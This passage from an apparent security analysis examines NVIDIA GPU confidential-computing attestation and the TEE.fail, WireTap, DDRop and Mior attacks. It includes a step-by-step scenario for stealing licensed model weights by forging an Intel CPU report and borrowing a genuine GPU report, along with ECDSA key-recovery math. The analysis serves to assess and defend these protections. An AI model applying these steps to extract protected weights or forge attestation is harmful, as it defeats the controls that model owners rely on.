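Once the certificates pass, the verifier requests a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records, each with a label for the type of measurement, a size and a hash. Hashing every register and all of the GPU's memory would be impractical, so NVIDIA measures selected items that affect security. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list the main groups:

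- Settings fixed at manufacture, including the fuses that control debugging and block revoked firmware.
- Firmware stored on the card, known as the VBIOS, and firmware that the driver loads.
- The state of the hardware after boot, including the firewall that blocks the host from GPU memory.
- Settings that can change while the GPU is running.

The report also records whether the GPU is in confidential, ordinary or developer mode. Developer mode lets programmers measure the speed of their code. It uses the same data paths as confidential mode but turns on performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what a program is doing. A verifier protecting valuable weights should reject a GPU in developer mode.

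A separate block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. NVIDIA releases the two independently, so the verifier needs a reference manifest for each. Each manifest has its own signature and certificate chain, and the verifier again supplies its own copy of the root certificate. If the measurements match, software in the VM can switch the GPU to a "ready" state and start using it.

The security company CENSUS tested this process on H100 machines in Google's cloud. Its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) notes that the report does not record the ready state. This state stops a VM from using a GPU it has not checked, but proves nothing to a remote model owner.

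CENSUS identified a larger limitation, which is that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could load genuine firmware, obtain a GPU report that passes verification, and then tamper with the encrypted session. The CPU's report, or a check covered by that report, therefore has to show that the VM is running the right driver.

### The encrypted session with the CPU

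The GPU and the VM exchange data over PCIe, the connection between a processor and its expansion cards. The design treats this connection as untrusted, so the GPU and the VM establish encryption keys using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for identifying devices and setting up secure connections. The driver starts the session, and the GSP responds.

The two sides create a shared secret by Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In its textbook form, the driver picks a random number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ, and the GPU picks a random number *b* and sends *g*ᵇ, where *g* is a public value and the arithmetic takes place in a suitable mathematical group. Both can compute

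*S* = (*g*ᵇ)ᵃ = (*g*ᵃ)ᵇ.

Someone watching the connection sees *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ but cannot feasibly compute *S* from them. The two sides derive 44 keys from *S*. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with SEC2, and 32 protect the eight copy engines, which move bulk data. Each copy engine has four keys, because ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel each use a separate key for each direction.

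When a program sends model weights to the GPU, the driver encrypts them and places them in a staging buffer (or bounce buffer) in memory that the host can read. A copy engine fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it into the protected part of GPU memory. The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds a tag that reveals any tampering. Both sides also count messages, and the receiver relies on its own count, so it rejects a recorded message that an attacker sends again later.

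Diffie-Hellman alone does not show who is at the other end. A genuine driver requests the report from the GPU it exchanged keys with, but an impostor VM can present a report borrowed from another GPU.

Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic between the VM and the GPU and found that encryption protects the contents of messages better than their metadata. The queues that carry commands to the GSP have unencrypted headers and pointers. A hostile host can use them to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so it also sends its task-completion signals unprotected. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

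None of these leaks exposes the weights or an attestation key. However, Gu and colleagues could not fully check the path that carries the weights, because it runs through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software. They saw CUDA request the right encryption keys and inferred that it used them to encrypt the data. Asad and Grunseid later found more direct evidence in a performance study of the Blackwell B200. While moving 8.25 GiB of data from the GPU to the CPU, they recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, so bulk data in that direction appears to be encrypted.

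### How the keys compare with Intel's

| Key | Where it comes from | Where the device uses it | Does it cross external memory? | Does an update change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel PCK | Derived from the fused root provisioning key and the patch level | An Intel enclave on the main processor cores | Yes, in encrypted form | Yes |
| NVIDIA device identity key | Fuses | A security processor inside the GPU, probably SEC2 | No, if NVIDIA's description is right | No |
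| Intel attestation key | Derived inside the Quoting Enclave, according to CENSUS | The Quoting Enclave, on the main processor cores | Yes, in encrypted form | Yes |
| NVIDIA attestation key | Derived from a fused secret and firmware measurements | A security processor inside the GPU; sources disagree on which | NVIDIA does not say | Yes, if the measured firmware changes |

In Intel's design, Intel and the processor both derive the private half of the PCK, and an enclave on the processor uses it. CENSUS's statement that only Intel can access this key does not fit that design.

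Foreshadow and SGAxe both depended on Intel's enclaves sharing cores with other software, including the attacker's. The H100's security processors run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. An attacker who rents or owns an H100 can run any program on its compute cores, but ordinarily not on the security processors, which have access to the identity key. The known SGX software attacks therefore do not transfer directly, although a bug in the signed firmware could still let an attacker in.

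An enclave's memory is in the server's ordinary memory modules, so the processor sends enclave data across an external bus, where an attacker with an interposer can record the encrypted traffic. The H100's memory, whereas, is in the same package as the chip. Nertney considers it safe from common physical tools such as interposers, and NVIDIA leaves it unencrypted. An attacker who tapped it would read the weights directly, but Gu and colleagues judge that tapping the memory would be technically difficult, with a high risk of destroying the chip.

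Intel can clearly recover from a key theft more easily than NVIDIA, because a patched processor derives a new PCK. NVIDIA made its most important key, the H100's identity key, harder to reach than Intel's, but it can't replace that key. Anyone who has copied it can certify an attestation key of their own.

### What outsiders cannot check

NVIDIA's public documents omit several facts that would help in assessing the risk of a leak. The white paper does not say whether the fused key is encrypted, as Intel's fused secrets are. If it is not, an attacker who read the fuses would immediately have a usable key. Gu and colleagues refer to a "fused secret" that goes into the attestation key, but it is unclear whether this is the identity key or a separate value. If it is the identity key, anyone who steals it can also compute the GPU's attestation key for every firmware version.

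The firewall between the host and the GPU is similarly opaque. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read all 16 MB of the H100's main control-register space, in more than four million steps. With confidential mode off, about 8% of the locations returned a value. With it on, nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 still returned something else. Some of these registers must stay open for the operator to manage the GPU, and the researchers did not show that any of them is dangerous. They asked NVIDIA what the registers do.

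NVIDIA's firmware is also closed, and since the T4, a GPU from 2018, NVIDIA has encrypted some of it to make it harder for attackers to search for flaws, which also slows down independent researchers. Intel publishes the source code of its Quoting Enclave, and CENSUS rebuilt the TDX version from source and obtained the same hash as Intel's signed copy. Outsiders can therefore check the program that handles Intel's attestation key for mistakes and confirm that it is the one in use. This did not prevent the SGX key thefts, because the flaws were in the processor rather than the enclave's code. With an H100, a matching measurement shows that the GPU is running the firmware NVIDIA listed in its manifest, but customers must trust NVIDIA about what that firmware does.

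### What changed with Blackwell

NVIDIA originally planned to encrypt the H100's traffic over NVLink, the fast connection that joins GPUs in a server. It dropped that encryption to improve performance when it released its protected mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100). The mode gives one VM all eight GPUs and the four switches between them, and attestation covers the switches too. But someone able to tap the links between the GPUs could read or alter the traffic. Blackwell GPUs keep the fused signing key, and servers built with them, such as the HGX B200 and B300, encrypt NVLink traffic.

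The B300 also lets the host divide a server among several confidential tenants, giving each a group of one, two, four or eight GPUs. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a performance study of these systems, a tenant can check that its GPUs are in confidential mode and that the connections visible to it are healthy. But the tenant cannot yet get attestation evidence for the host program that configures the switches, or for the routing tables inside them. If the host misroutes traffic, the tenant has to rely on NVLink encryption to keep that traffic secret.

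A larger change, trusted I/O, has been slower to arrive. The GPU cannot now read the VM's private memory, so the driver must encrypt all data in software and pass it through staging buffers. Trusted I/O would let an approved GPU access that memory directly. It combines three standards: SPDM authenticates the GPU, TDISP controls when the GPU may join or leave the VM's protected area, and IDE encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware. The CPU must also support trusted I/O, through Intel's TDX Connect or AMD's SEV-TIO.

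NVIDIA covers this kind of direct access in its white paper on Hopper and Blackwell security, but the software has lagged behind. Gu and colleagues found from the release notes for driver version 590 that both generations still used staging buffers. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid found that B200 GPUs with driver version 595 still used staging buffers. They measured transfers at about 10 GB per second, with encryption for each GPU limited to roughly one CPU core.

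Trusted I/O will make the GPU's identity more important. Today, an impostor GPU can see only what the driver sends it. Under TDX Connect, the VM has to accept the device into its trusted computing base, and the device can then read and write the private memory that the TDX module has mapped for it. An impostor that used a stolen identity key to gain the VM's acceptance would have the same access.

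Sources also disagree about which engine does what on Blackwell. Gu and colleagues concluded from reading NVIDIA's driver that a Blackwell GPU can start the GSP through SEC2. According to the Linux kernel documentation, SEC2 plays no part in that process on either Hopper or Blackwell.

### How other devices hold their identity

NVIDIA has published more detail about the ConnectX-8, one of its network cards. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a chain of six certificates that follows the industry standard DICE. In DICE, each stage of the boot derives a key for the next stage from a device secret and a measurement of the next stage's code. The first three certificates are in the card's firmware image. NVIDIA installs the fourth during manufacture and keeps it in write-protected memory. The card generates the last two each time it boots and holds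 them in volatile memory. It signs its measurements with the sixth certificate's key.

One of the two certificates generated at boot contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first piece of updatable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. A verifier can therefore tell which firmware a signing key belongs to. If an attacker steals the key through a bug in version 5 of the firmware, the certificate still identifies version 5, so a verifier that no longer accepts that version can reject the certificate.

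Gu and colleagues describe the H100's attestation certificate as containing the public attestation key, but they don't mention a firmware hash. If the certificate has none, someone who stole an attestation key from a buggy firmware version could still use it after NVIDIA fixes the bug, by signing a report that lists the new version's measurements. The certificate would still have a valid signature from the identity key, and nothing in the certificate would show the attestation key's age. NVIDIA may well have prevented this in a way it has not described.

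The ConnectX-8 also lets customers add their own certificate chains, so a data-centre owner can mark its cards instead of relying only on NVIDIA's certificates.

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed for data-centre chips. Each chip's fuses store a scrambled secret unique to that chip. Dedicated hardware unscrambles the secret and puts it in a key vault, whose contents firmware can use for cryptographic operations but cannot read. The boot ROM derives the device's identity key from this secret, then further keys for each layer of firmware, as in DICE. Outsiders can inspect the hardware design, ROM and firmware, but they still have to trust the manufacturer to build the published design correctly. The same access to the H100's design, ROM and firmware would settle most of the questions that remain open about it.

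Caliptra also offers some protection if the secret leaks at the factory. After delivery, the owner can burn more random data into the fuses, and the chip combines it with the original secret to derive a second identity key. A thief who copied only the factory secret cannot compute that key. This works only if the owner records the new identity while the chip is in trusted custody and verifiers require it.

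## TEE.fail: a stolen CPU key and a borrowed GPU report

On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, working with Stephan van Schaik, the first author of CacheOut, published the TEE.fail attack. Without breaking a GPU, they passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running unprotected workloads. They stole the PCK of an Intel server processor, used it to forge the CPU report, and supplied a genuine GPU report from a different computer.

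Intel's PCK, unlike NVIDIA's identity key, crosses the server's memory bus in encrypted form. An attacker with a cheap tap on the bus can exploit a weakness in the encryption.

### WireTap, the DDR4 forerunner

An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. A passive one records the traffic without changing it. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker who watches the bus can work out which parts of its memory an enclave is using, because the addresses cross the bus unencrypted. The published cost of such a setup was around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that such attacks needed expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory.

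WireTap, which largely the same team disclosed on 30 September 2025, undermined that argument. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the researchers extracted an SGX server's attestation key using a passive interposer they built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the attack took under 45 minutes, and Intel's verification library accepted the forged reports. The team used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received a secret seed that the network shares with its trusted machines.

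WireTap worked on third-generation Xeon processors, which use DDR4 memory. Newer Xeons use faster DDR5, and nobody had yet shown this kind of attack on server-grade DDR5. *TEE.fail*, a poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), describes how they did it, again for under $1,000, using outdated logic analysers not designed for the job. The Ritual engineer puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

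TEE.fail tested fifth-generation Xeons and AMD's Zen 5 server processors, and Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected. These include the processors that confidential GPUs depend on, since NVIDIA requires a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD's equivalent.

### How encrypted memory gave away a key

Server processors encrypt enclave memory with AES-XTS, a method that takes the memory address into account. In simplified form, the processor stores a block of data *m* at address *a* as

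*C* = *E*ₖₑᵧ(*a*, *m*),

where the key never leaves the processor. Someone watching the bus sees *C* and cannot decrypt it. But the method is deterministic: the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, for as long as the key stays the same. The observer can't read a value but can tell when it comes back.

SGX on personal computers did not have this weakness. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the PC version's encryption also mixed in a value that changed with every write, so identical data looked different each time. Intel dropped this protection, and the checks against altered or replayed memory, when it moved SGX to servers. The change raised the memory a machine could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB. A large model could not run in 512 MB, so the redesign that introduced the weakness also made confidential AI servers practical.

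Recognising repeated values is enough to recover a signing key. The software signs with the PCK using ECDSA. For each signature, it picks a new secret number *k* and multiplies a public point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, it splits *k* into short pieces, prepares a table with one entry for each value a piece can take, and looks up the entry for each piece. The entries are not secret, but the order in which the software looks them up reveals *k*.

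The attack therefore runs as follows:

1. The attacker has Intel's enclave produce a signature. The owner of any SGX machine can do this.

2. While the enclave fills its table, the interposer records the ciphertexts of the entries. The attacker compiles these into a dictionary.

3. While the enclave uses the table, the attacker matches the ciphertext of each entry it looks up against the dictionary and learns *k* piece by piece.

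4. The attacker calculates the private key from *k* and the finished signature.

The last step is school algebra with remainders. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *q*,

where *z* is a hash of the signed message, *d* is the private key and *q* is a public constant. Once *k* is known, everything except *d* is known too, and

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *z*) mod *q*.

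One signature is enough to recover the key. The attacker also controls the operating system, so he can place the data he needs on the one memory module he is watching, force the processor to fetch it from there rather than from its cache, and pause the enclave at the right moments.

The machine that Chuang and colleagues attacked had the status "UpToDate". TCB recovery does not help, because although Intel can have a patched processor derive a new PCK, the owner can watch the bus again and extract that key too. Intel told the researchers that microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine. According to Sakurai, a real fix requires new hardware, and waiting for it is not a realistic plan in 2026.

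### Why TDX falls with SGX

TEE.fail extracted the PCK, the key that certifies attestation keys, from Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave, whereas WireTap extracted an attestation key. Anyone with the PCK can certify their own attestation key and no longer needs Intel's Quoting Enclave.

TDX relies on the same enclave as SGX, so an attacker with one stolen PCK can forge reports for both. According to the Ritual engineer, the team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified as "UpToDate". A real attacker would copy in the measurements the verifier expects.

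TEE.fail also demonstrates an attack on a non-production copy of BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum ecosystem that uses TDX and processes millions of dollars' worth of transactions each month. A dishonest operator could use the attack to extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

The theft exposes only one machine's identity, but a verifier cannot tell that a compromised key produced a report, as the test-equipment company Keysight (2025) points out in discussing WireTap. Keysight calls this a "break once, run everywhere" attack. The verifier has to learn of the theft some other way, as it could after Intel revoked the researchers' key.

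### A genuine report from somebody else's GPU

A forged TDX report is not enough to impersonate a confidential GPU server, because the verifier also requires a report from NVIDIA's hardware. Chuang and colleagues had no NVIDIA key to forge that report, but they found that they could borrow a genuine one.

An NVIDIA report shows that a genuine GPU in confidential mode, running specific firmware, signed a specific nonce. The report was not tied to the confidential VM that presented it, so a verifier could not tell from it which VM was using the GPU, or even which computer the GPU was in.

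The researchers tested this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running packaged applications inside TDX. After subverting the TDX attestation, they presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then broke the guarantees of two applications built on dstack, one for hosting Jupyter notebooks (interactive documents that run code) and the other a chat interface for a language model. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran outside any TEE, so a user who had checked both the TDX and NVIDIA reports would still have sent prompts to an unprotected machine.

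An intact CPU prevents this trick. The CPU report shows that the VM is running the right NVIDIA driver, which requests the GPU report from the GPU it has exchanged keys with. An attacker cannot make the driver fetch a report from elsewhere without changing the VM's measurements. Asad and colleagues therefore call the CPU the "attestation trust anchor" of a GPU server. Once an attacker can forge the CPU report, the GPU report shows only that a suitable GPU exists somewhere.

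A single result for both devices can hide this dependence. Intel's attestation service offers a combined check, which Intel recommends over checking the GPU alone. The service's client software collects the two pieces of evidence separately. Intel checks the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA's service, and puts both results in one signed token. In Intel's sample token, each GPU's entry records a good certificate, a verified signature, a matching nonce, the expected firmware and disabled debugging, but a borrowed report would produce the same results.

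### How an attacker would obtain the weights

The researchers attacked applications that protect users' data. The same method should work against a model owner who releases weights to a remote server, including a newer one, because the verifier checks the same pair of reports on Blackwell, as Asad and Grunseid describe. Suppose that a dishonest customer has licensed a model to run on its own premises:

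1. The customer extracts the PCK from one fully updated Intel server. This can be any server with a suitable processor. It does not need a GPU, and it does not need to have held the weights.

2. The customer rents a confidential VM with an H100 from a cloud company. As the tenant, it controls the software in that VM, so it can ask the GPU for a report on any nonce it chooses.

3. The customer asks the key broker for the weights key, as a licensed user normally would.

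4. The verifier sends a nonce for the GPU. The customer forwards it to the rented H100, which signs a genuine report, and passes the report back.

5. The customer writes a TDX report listing the measurements of the approved VM image. It knows these values because the model owner supplied the image. It adds the verifier's nonce and a public key of its own, and signs with the stolen identity.

6. The verifier finds two valid certificate chains, fresh nonces and the right measurements. The broker encrypts the weights key to the customer's public key.

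7. The customer decrypts the model on an ordinary computer and ends the rental.

The weights never reach the rented GPU, so its protections can't keep them secret. The cloud company sees a tenant requesting attestation reports, as tenants of confidential GPUs normally do. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event when the workload starts. More frequent checks would limit some other attacks but wouldn't stop this one, because the attacker has the weights after the first check.

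An attacker can forge the CPU report far from the processor whose key was stolen, which makes forgery the more flexible route. But a customer with physical access to the approved server may not need to forge anything. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret Network, whose validators (the computers that run the blockchain) all share a single master key. They could have used the PCK to pass off a false machine as a validator, but instead they monitored the memory bus of a genuine node, whose attestation remained accurate throughout. They extracted the private key that the node's enclave used for key exchange and used it to obtain the master key.

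Model weights could be exposed in much the same way. If an interposer recovered the private key that the TEE creates for a session while the VM was using it, the customer could decrypt the broker's reply. Nobody has demonstrated this against a model server, and success would depend on how the server's software handles the key. But the possibility means that moving Intel's attestation keys somewhere safer would not by itself make the memory safe.

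### What the researchers did not show

TEE.fail presented an authentic GPU report. It did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU, read the H100's fuses, alter its firmware or get into its memory. The attack therefore provides no evidence that NVIDIA's identity key is easy to steal, and it leaves NVIDIA with no stolen key to revoke.

The result on AMD is narrower than the one on Intel. Zen 5 processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading a confidential VM's encrypted memory but does not protect against someone reading the memory bus. The team used an interposer to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a confidential VM. OpenSSL's code was constant-time, meaning it was written so that its timing does not depend on the secret, but this does not stop the ciphertexts from repeating.

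Those keys belonged to a program in the VM. The poster reports no theft of the VCEK, the key with which an AMD processor signs its attestation reports, and Sakurai says SGX and TDX are the systems that keep their attestation keys in main memory. The GPU trick as the team performed it therefore needs an Intel key. A model owner could reduce the risk of this forgery by accepting only AMD hosts, but someone with physical access to those hosts could still extract secrets from their memory.

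### Repairs that depend on the CPU key

A fresh nonce is the standard defence against old reports, but it doesn't stop an attacker from borrowing a report from a rented GPU, which is online and signs the new nonce within moments. Using the same nonce for both devices doesn't help, because the attacker copies it into the forged CPU report and forwards it to the GPU.

A better idea is to put the GPU's evidence inside the CPU report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that does this for servers belonging to unknown providers. The VM first obtains the NVIDIA report, combines it with details of the machine, and embeds the result in the part of the TDX report reserved for the VM's own data. That field holds only 64 bytes, so in practice it must contain a hash:

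*user data* = *H*(*GPU report*, *machine details*).

This improves security when the CPU is intact, because measured software inside the VM has approved one particular GPU report and nobody can swap in another without invalidating the CPU's signature. But an attacker with a stolen PCK can compute the same hash over the borrowed report and sign it. The system also requires all later attestation requests from a VM to come from the same IP address, which makes it harder to copy a VM's disk and start it elsewhere. A dishonest provider can still send the borrowed report through the registered address.

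The industry is standardising how verifiers should describe such links. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, defines a combined result for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The model owner should release secrets only if the verifier has established that all the components are trusted and bound together. An optional field records whether they are provably bound, as "true", "false" or "unknown".

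This field is useful, but it can be no more reliable than the evidence behind it. A verifier that combines two unrelated reports today should presumably set it to "unknown". If the verifier sets it to "true" because the CPU report contains a hash of the GPU report, someone who has stolen the PCK can also get "true" by forging the CPU report.

Trusted I/O, which lets an approved GPU read a VM's private memory directly, looks more promising, but a forger could still get around it. The processor takes part in pairing the two devices, which would make it harder to put an impostor GPU into a genuine machine. However, the forger doesn't need to defeat trusted I/O on a real machine, because the model owner learns of the pairing from signed evidence, and the forger can sign a CPU report describing a VM that has completed it. NVIDIA also says that the accompanying hardware encryption guards the PCIe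 link against physical attack, but TEE.fail targets the connection between the CPU and its memory modules. The draft by Kostal and colleagues labels each GPU report with its purpose, so that a report made for one mode cannot serve for another, but an attacker can rent a GPU in the required mode.

Having the GPU sign a statement about the VM would not solve the problem, even though the attacker has no NVIDIA key. Suppose the GPU's report included the VM's public key. The attacker could connect the rented GPU to a VM running his own software, have the GPU sign that VM's public key, and then forge a CPU report that ties the same key to an approved VM. The GPU's report would contain the correct key for the connected VM but would not show what software that VM was running.

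The same difficulty affects OpenAI's 2024 proposal to let only authorised GPUs decrypt weights. If the broker encrypted the weights key to a key inside the GPU, an attacker with a borrowed report could no longer decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer and would have to load them into the genuine GPU. But the GPU would also have to prevent the weights from being read back out. The present design trusts the VM to control what leaves GPU memory, and a protection that survived the theft of a CPU key could not rely on that trust.

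The checks that still work rely on something an attacker cannot sign or change. Intel's certificate ties a stolen PCK to one processor, so a verifier that accepts only known processors in known places can reject that key.

### Who is responsible for the memory bus

Intel and AMD do not consider TEE.fail a flaw they have to fix. Intel said in its notice that the research does not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, says AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Both companies had already taken this position when another team disclosed Battering RAM, an attack that uses an interposer to redirect memory addresses on DDR4 machines. SecurityWeek reported that Intel urged customers at the time to physically protect their machines.

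This division of labour is defensible for a server in a large cloud company's data centre. The Ritual engineer, who is critical of how blockchain projects use TEEs, says such sites have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance. An intruder or corrupt employee would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a live server and get the data out, and several people would probably notice.

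Intel and AMD rely on the operator for physical security, but Chuang and colleagues reply that many applications use TEEs precisely so that nobody has to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone with a valid report join from any location. Vendors have also not always made the limits of TEEs clear in their publicity. In an older blog post, NVIDIA says that a TEE blocks access by "anyone with physical access to the servers", but it does not promise this in its current threat model.

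The researchers have the stronger argument about attestation. A guarded building protects the data on the servers inside it, but someone can still extract a PCK from a processor elsewhere and use it to impersonate one of those servers. A verifier that accepts every genuine Intel processor will accept the impostor. Placing physical attacks out of scope therefore means trusting every owner of a suitable processor not to extract its key, including people the model owner has no dealings with.

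## DDRop and Mior: forged reports without a stolen key

An attacker can also get a false report with a valid signature without extracting the device's key, by changing what the device has recorded about a VM. Two attacks from 2026 did this to server processors of the kind that confidential GPUs depend on. DDRop, made public in September, forged reports on Intel TDX using a small circuit board on the memory bus. Mior, made public in November, forged them on AMD SEV-SNP without such a board.

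A "confused deputy" is a component that someone without its privileges tricks into misusing them. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde) applies the term to AMD's security processor, a co-processor that manages confidential VMs and signs their reports. The attack changes how the chip routes the security processor's memory accesses, which tricks the processor into writing values that the attacker controls. Unlike someone with a stolen key, an attacker who misuses a device needs that device for every new report.

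### Old data that still decrypts

Server processors encrypt the memory of confidential VMs but do not check that it is current. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, call the missing guarantee freshness. Suppose the processor writes *m*₁ at address *a* and later replaces it with *m*₂. The memory should then hold

*C*₂ = *E*ₖₑᵧ(*a*, *m*₂).

If the second write never arrives, the memory still holds *C*₁ = *E*ₖₑᵧ(*a*, *m*₁), which the processor encrypted with the correct key and address. The processor therefore decrypts *C*₁ without an error and continues with the old value *m*₁, so the attacker doesn't need to learn the key.

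The DDRop interposer exploits the way DDR5 memory handles errors. A memory module that receives a damaged command discards it and alerts the processor. The interposer damages a write command and blocks the alert, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses |
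| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic on a slowed-down bus |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards chosen writes at full speed |

Battering RAM's method does not work on DDR5, which has a redesigned command format. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers say DDRop is the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier attacks only read data.

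DDRop's interposer is also much easier to hide than earlier DDR5 interposers, which needed bulky laboratory equipment and a slower memory bus. It is a compact board of switches that an attacker can install in minutes. De Meulemeester and colleagues put the cost of parts for one system at $159 when built in a batch of ten, excluding assembly and development. They have published the designs and firmware.

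An attacker who controls the host needs only one brief visit to install the board and can do everything else in software. This weakens the argument that guards and cameras would catch an intruder at work. The researchers suggest that a technician with rack access could install the board, that somebody could plant it during shipping, or that law enforcement could compel access. If the server is on a customer's premises, the customer's own staff could install it.

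### From a dropped write to a false TDX report

Page tables translate the addresses a VM uses into physical locations in memory. On a TDX server, the TDX module, which is Intel's trusted firmware, controls the page tables for confidential VMs. This prevents the hypervisor, the host software that runs the VMs, from giving one VM access to another's memory.

The module first fills each new table with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the memory still holds data the attacker placed there earlier, which decrypts into working entries. The attacker's own VM can then reach any physical address, including the records in which TDX keeps each VM's settings and measurements. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time and needs no bug in the victim's software.

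They used this access in two ways:

- **Reading a victim's memory.** A production VM has debugging turned off, because debugging lets the host read its memory. TDX encrypts the victim's settings with a key the attacker lacks, so he can only overwrite them with data that decrypts to noise. Each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on, so five independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The host then copies the victim's memory in plain form through TDX's own debugging interface and restores the original settings. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status does not change.

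- **Forging a measurement.** The attacker starts a VM with software of his own choosing. Because that VM's records use its own key, he can write exact values into them, and he replaces the launch measurement with that of a legitimate image. When the VM requests a report, the TDX module supplies the false measurement. The result is a valid report, and the attacker never touches the signing key.

TDX has two memory-protection modes. The researchers enabled debugging on a victim's VM only in the default mode, logical integrity. The stricter mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents tampering between VMs that have different keys, but an attacker can still forge the measurement of their own VM. A model owner who required the stricter mode would therefore protect a genuine VM from this debugging attack, but could still release the weights to a VM with a forged measurement.

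DDRop also works against AMD SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX on DDR5 machines. The researchers report interfering with protected VMs on AMD, but they claim to forge reports only for TDX.

The researchers told Intel and AMD about the attack before publishing it. Both companies will probably treat it as out of scope, as they did with Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

### Mior: redirecting the security processor

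SEV-SNP relies on the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. The security processor fills in this table while SEV-SNP starts up. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how a team at ETH Zurich interfered with that step.

The researchers changed the chip's internal routing so that the security processor's writes went to a graphics card they controlled instead of main memory. They chose a card because they believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return them. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the table in main memory remained uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself, so the hypervisor could then rewrite the protections.

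In one test, the team turned on debugging for a confidential VM that had it disabled, then used the security processor's debugging commands to read and change the VM's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, so the security processor signed reports that described the harmless software.

*Mior* (2026), the researchers' summary, calls the attack "software-only", and the attacker does not have to open the server. But the attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, as well as a device such as a graphics card. For the tests, the team modified the BIOS to leave the memory-routing settings unlocked. AMD does not treat the BIOS as trusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker who has changed it. DDRop, by contrast, depends on the kind of physical access that AMD excludes from its threat model.

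On a GPU server, the operator could probably use one of the GPUs as the required card during start-up, while it is in ordinary mode, and switch it to confidential mode later, since he decides when to make that switch.

The team tested one processor, an EPYC 9135 from the Zen 5 generation. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no setup that let them change those chips' BIOS. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding turned on, because the attacker used the security processor to bypass the encryption.

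Skyfall, which became public the same week, reads secrets from SEV-SNP machines but does not forge reports. When a hypervisor makes a VM fail to start, the processor leaves part of the VM's saved state in its cache, where the hypervisor can read it. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key this way. They altered the test VM to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, but they say a real attacker could step through an unmodified VM until that moment. A VM that decrypts stored model weights might expose its key in the same way.

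### What a false VM could do with a genuine GPU

The remote model owner relies on the confidential VM to check the GPU and control the weights, so a fake VM undermines the GPU's protection even if the GPU's own key is safe. Neither team reported attacking a confidential GPU server, but this risk follows from how the VM and GPU attestation reports work together.

Suppose a dishonest operator starts a VM that copies every file it receives, and uses DDRop or Mior to give the VM the measurement of the approved image. The VM exchanges keys with a real H100 in the same server and obtains a real report from it. The verifier receives valid CPU and GPU reports, both with fresh nonces, and the key broker encrypts the weights key to the VM's public key. The VM decrypts the weights and sends a copy to the operator. The GPU has behaved correctly throughout, and its report is accurate.

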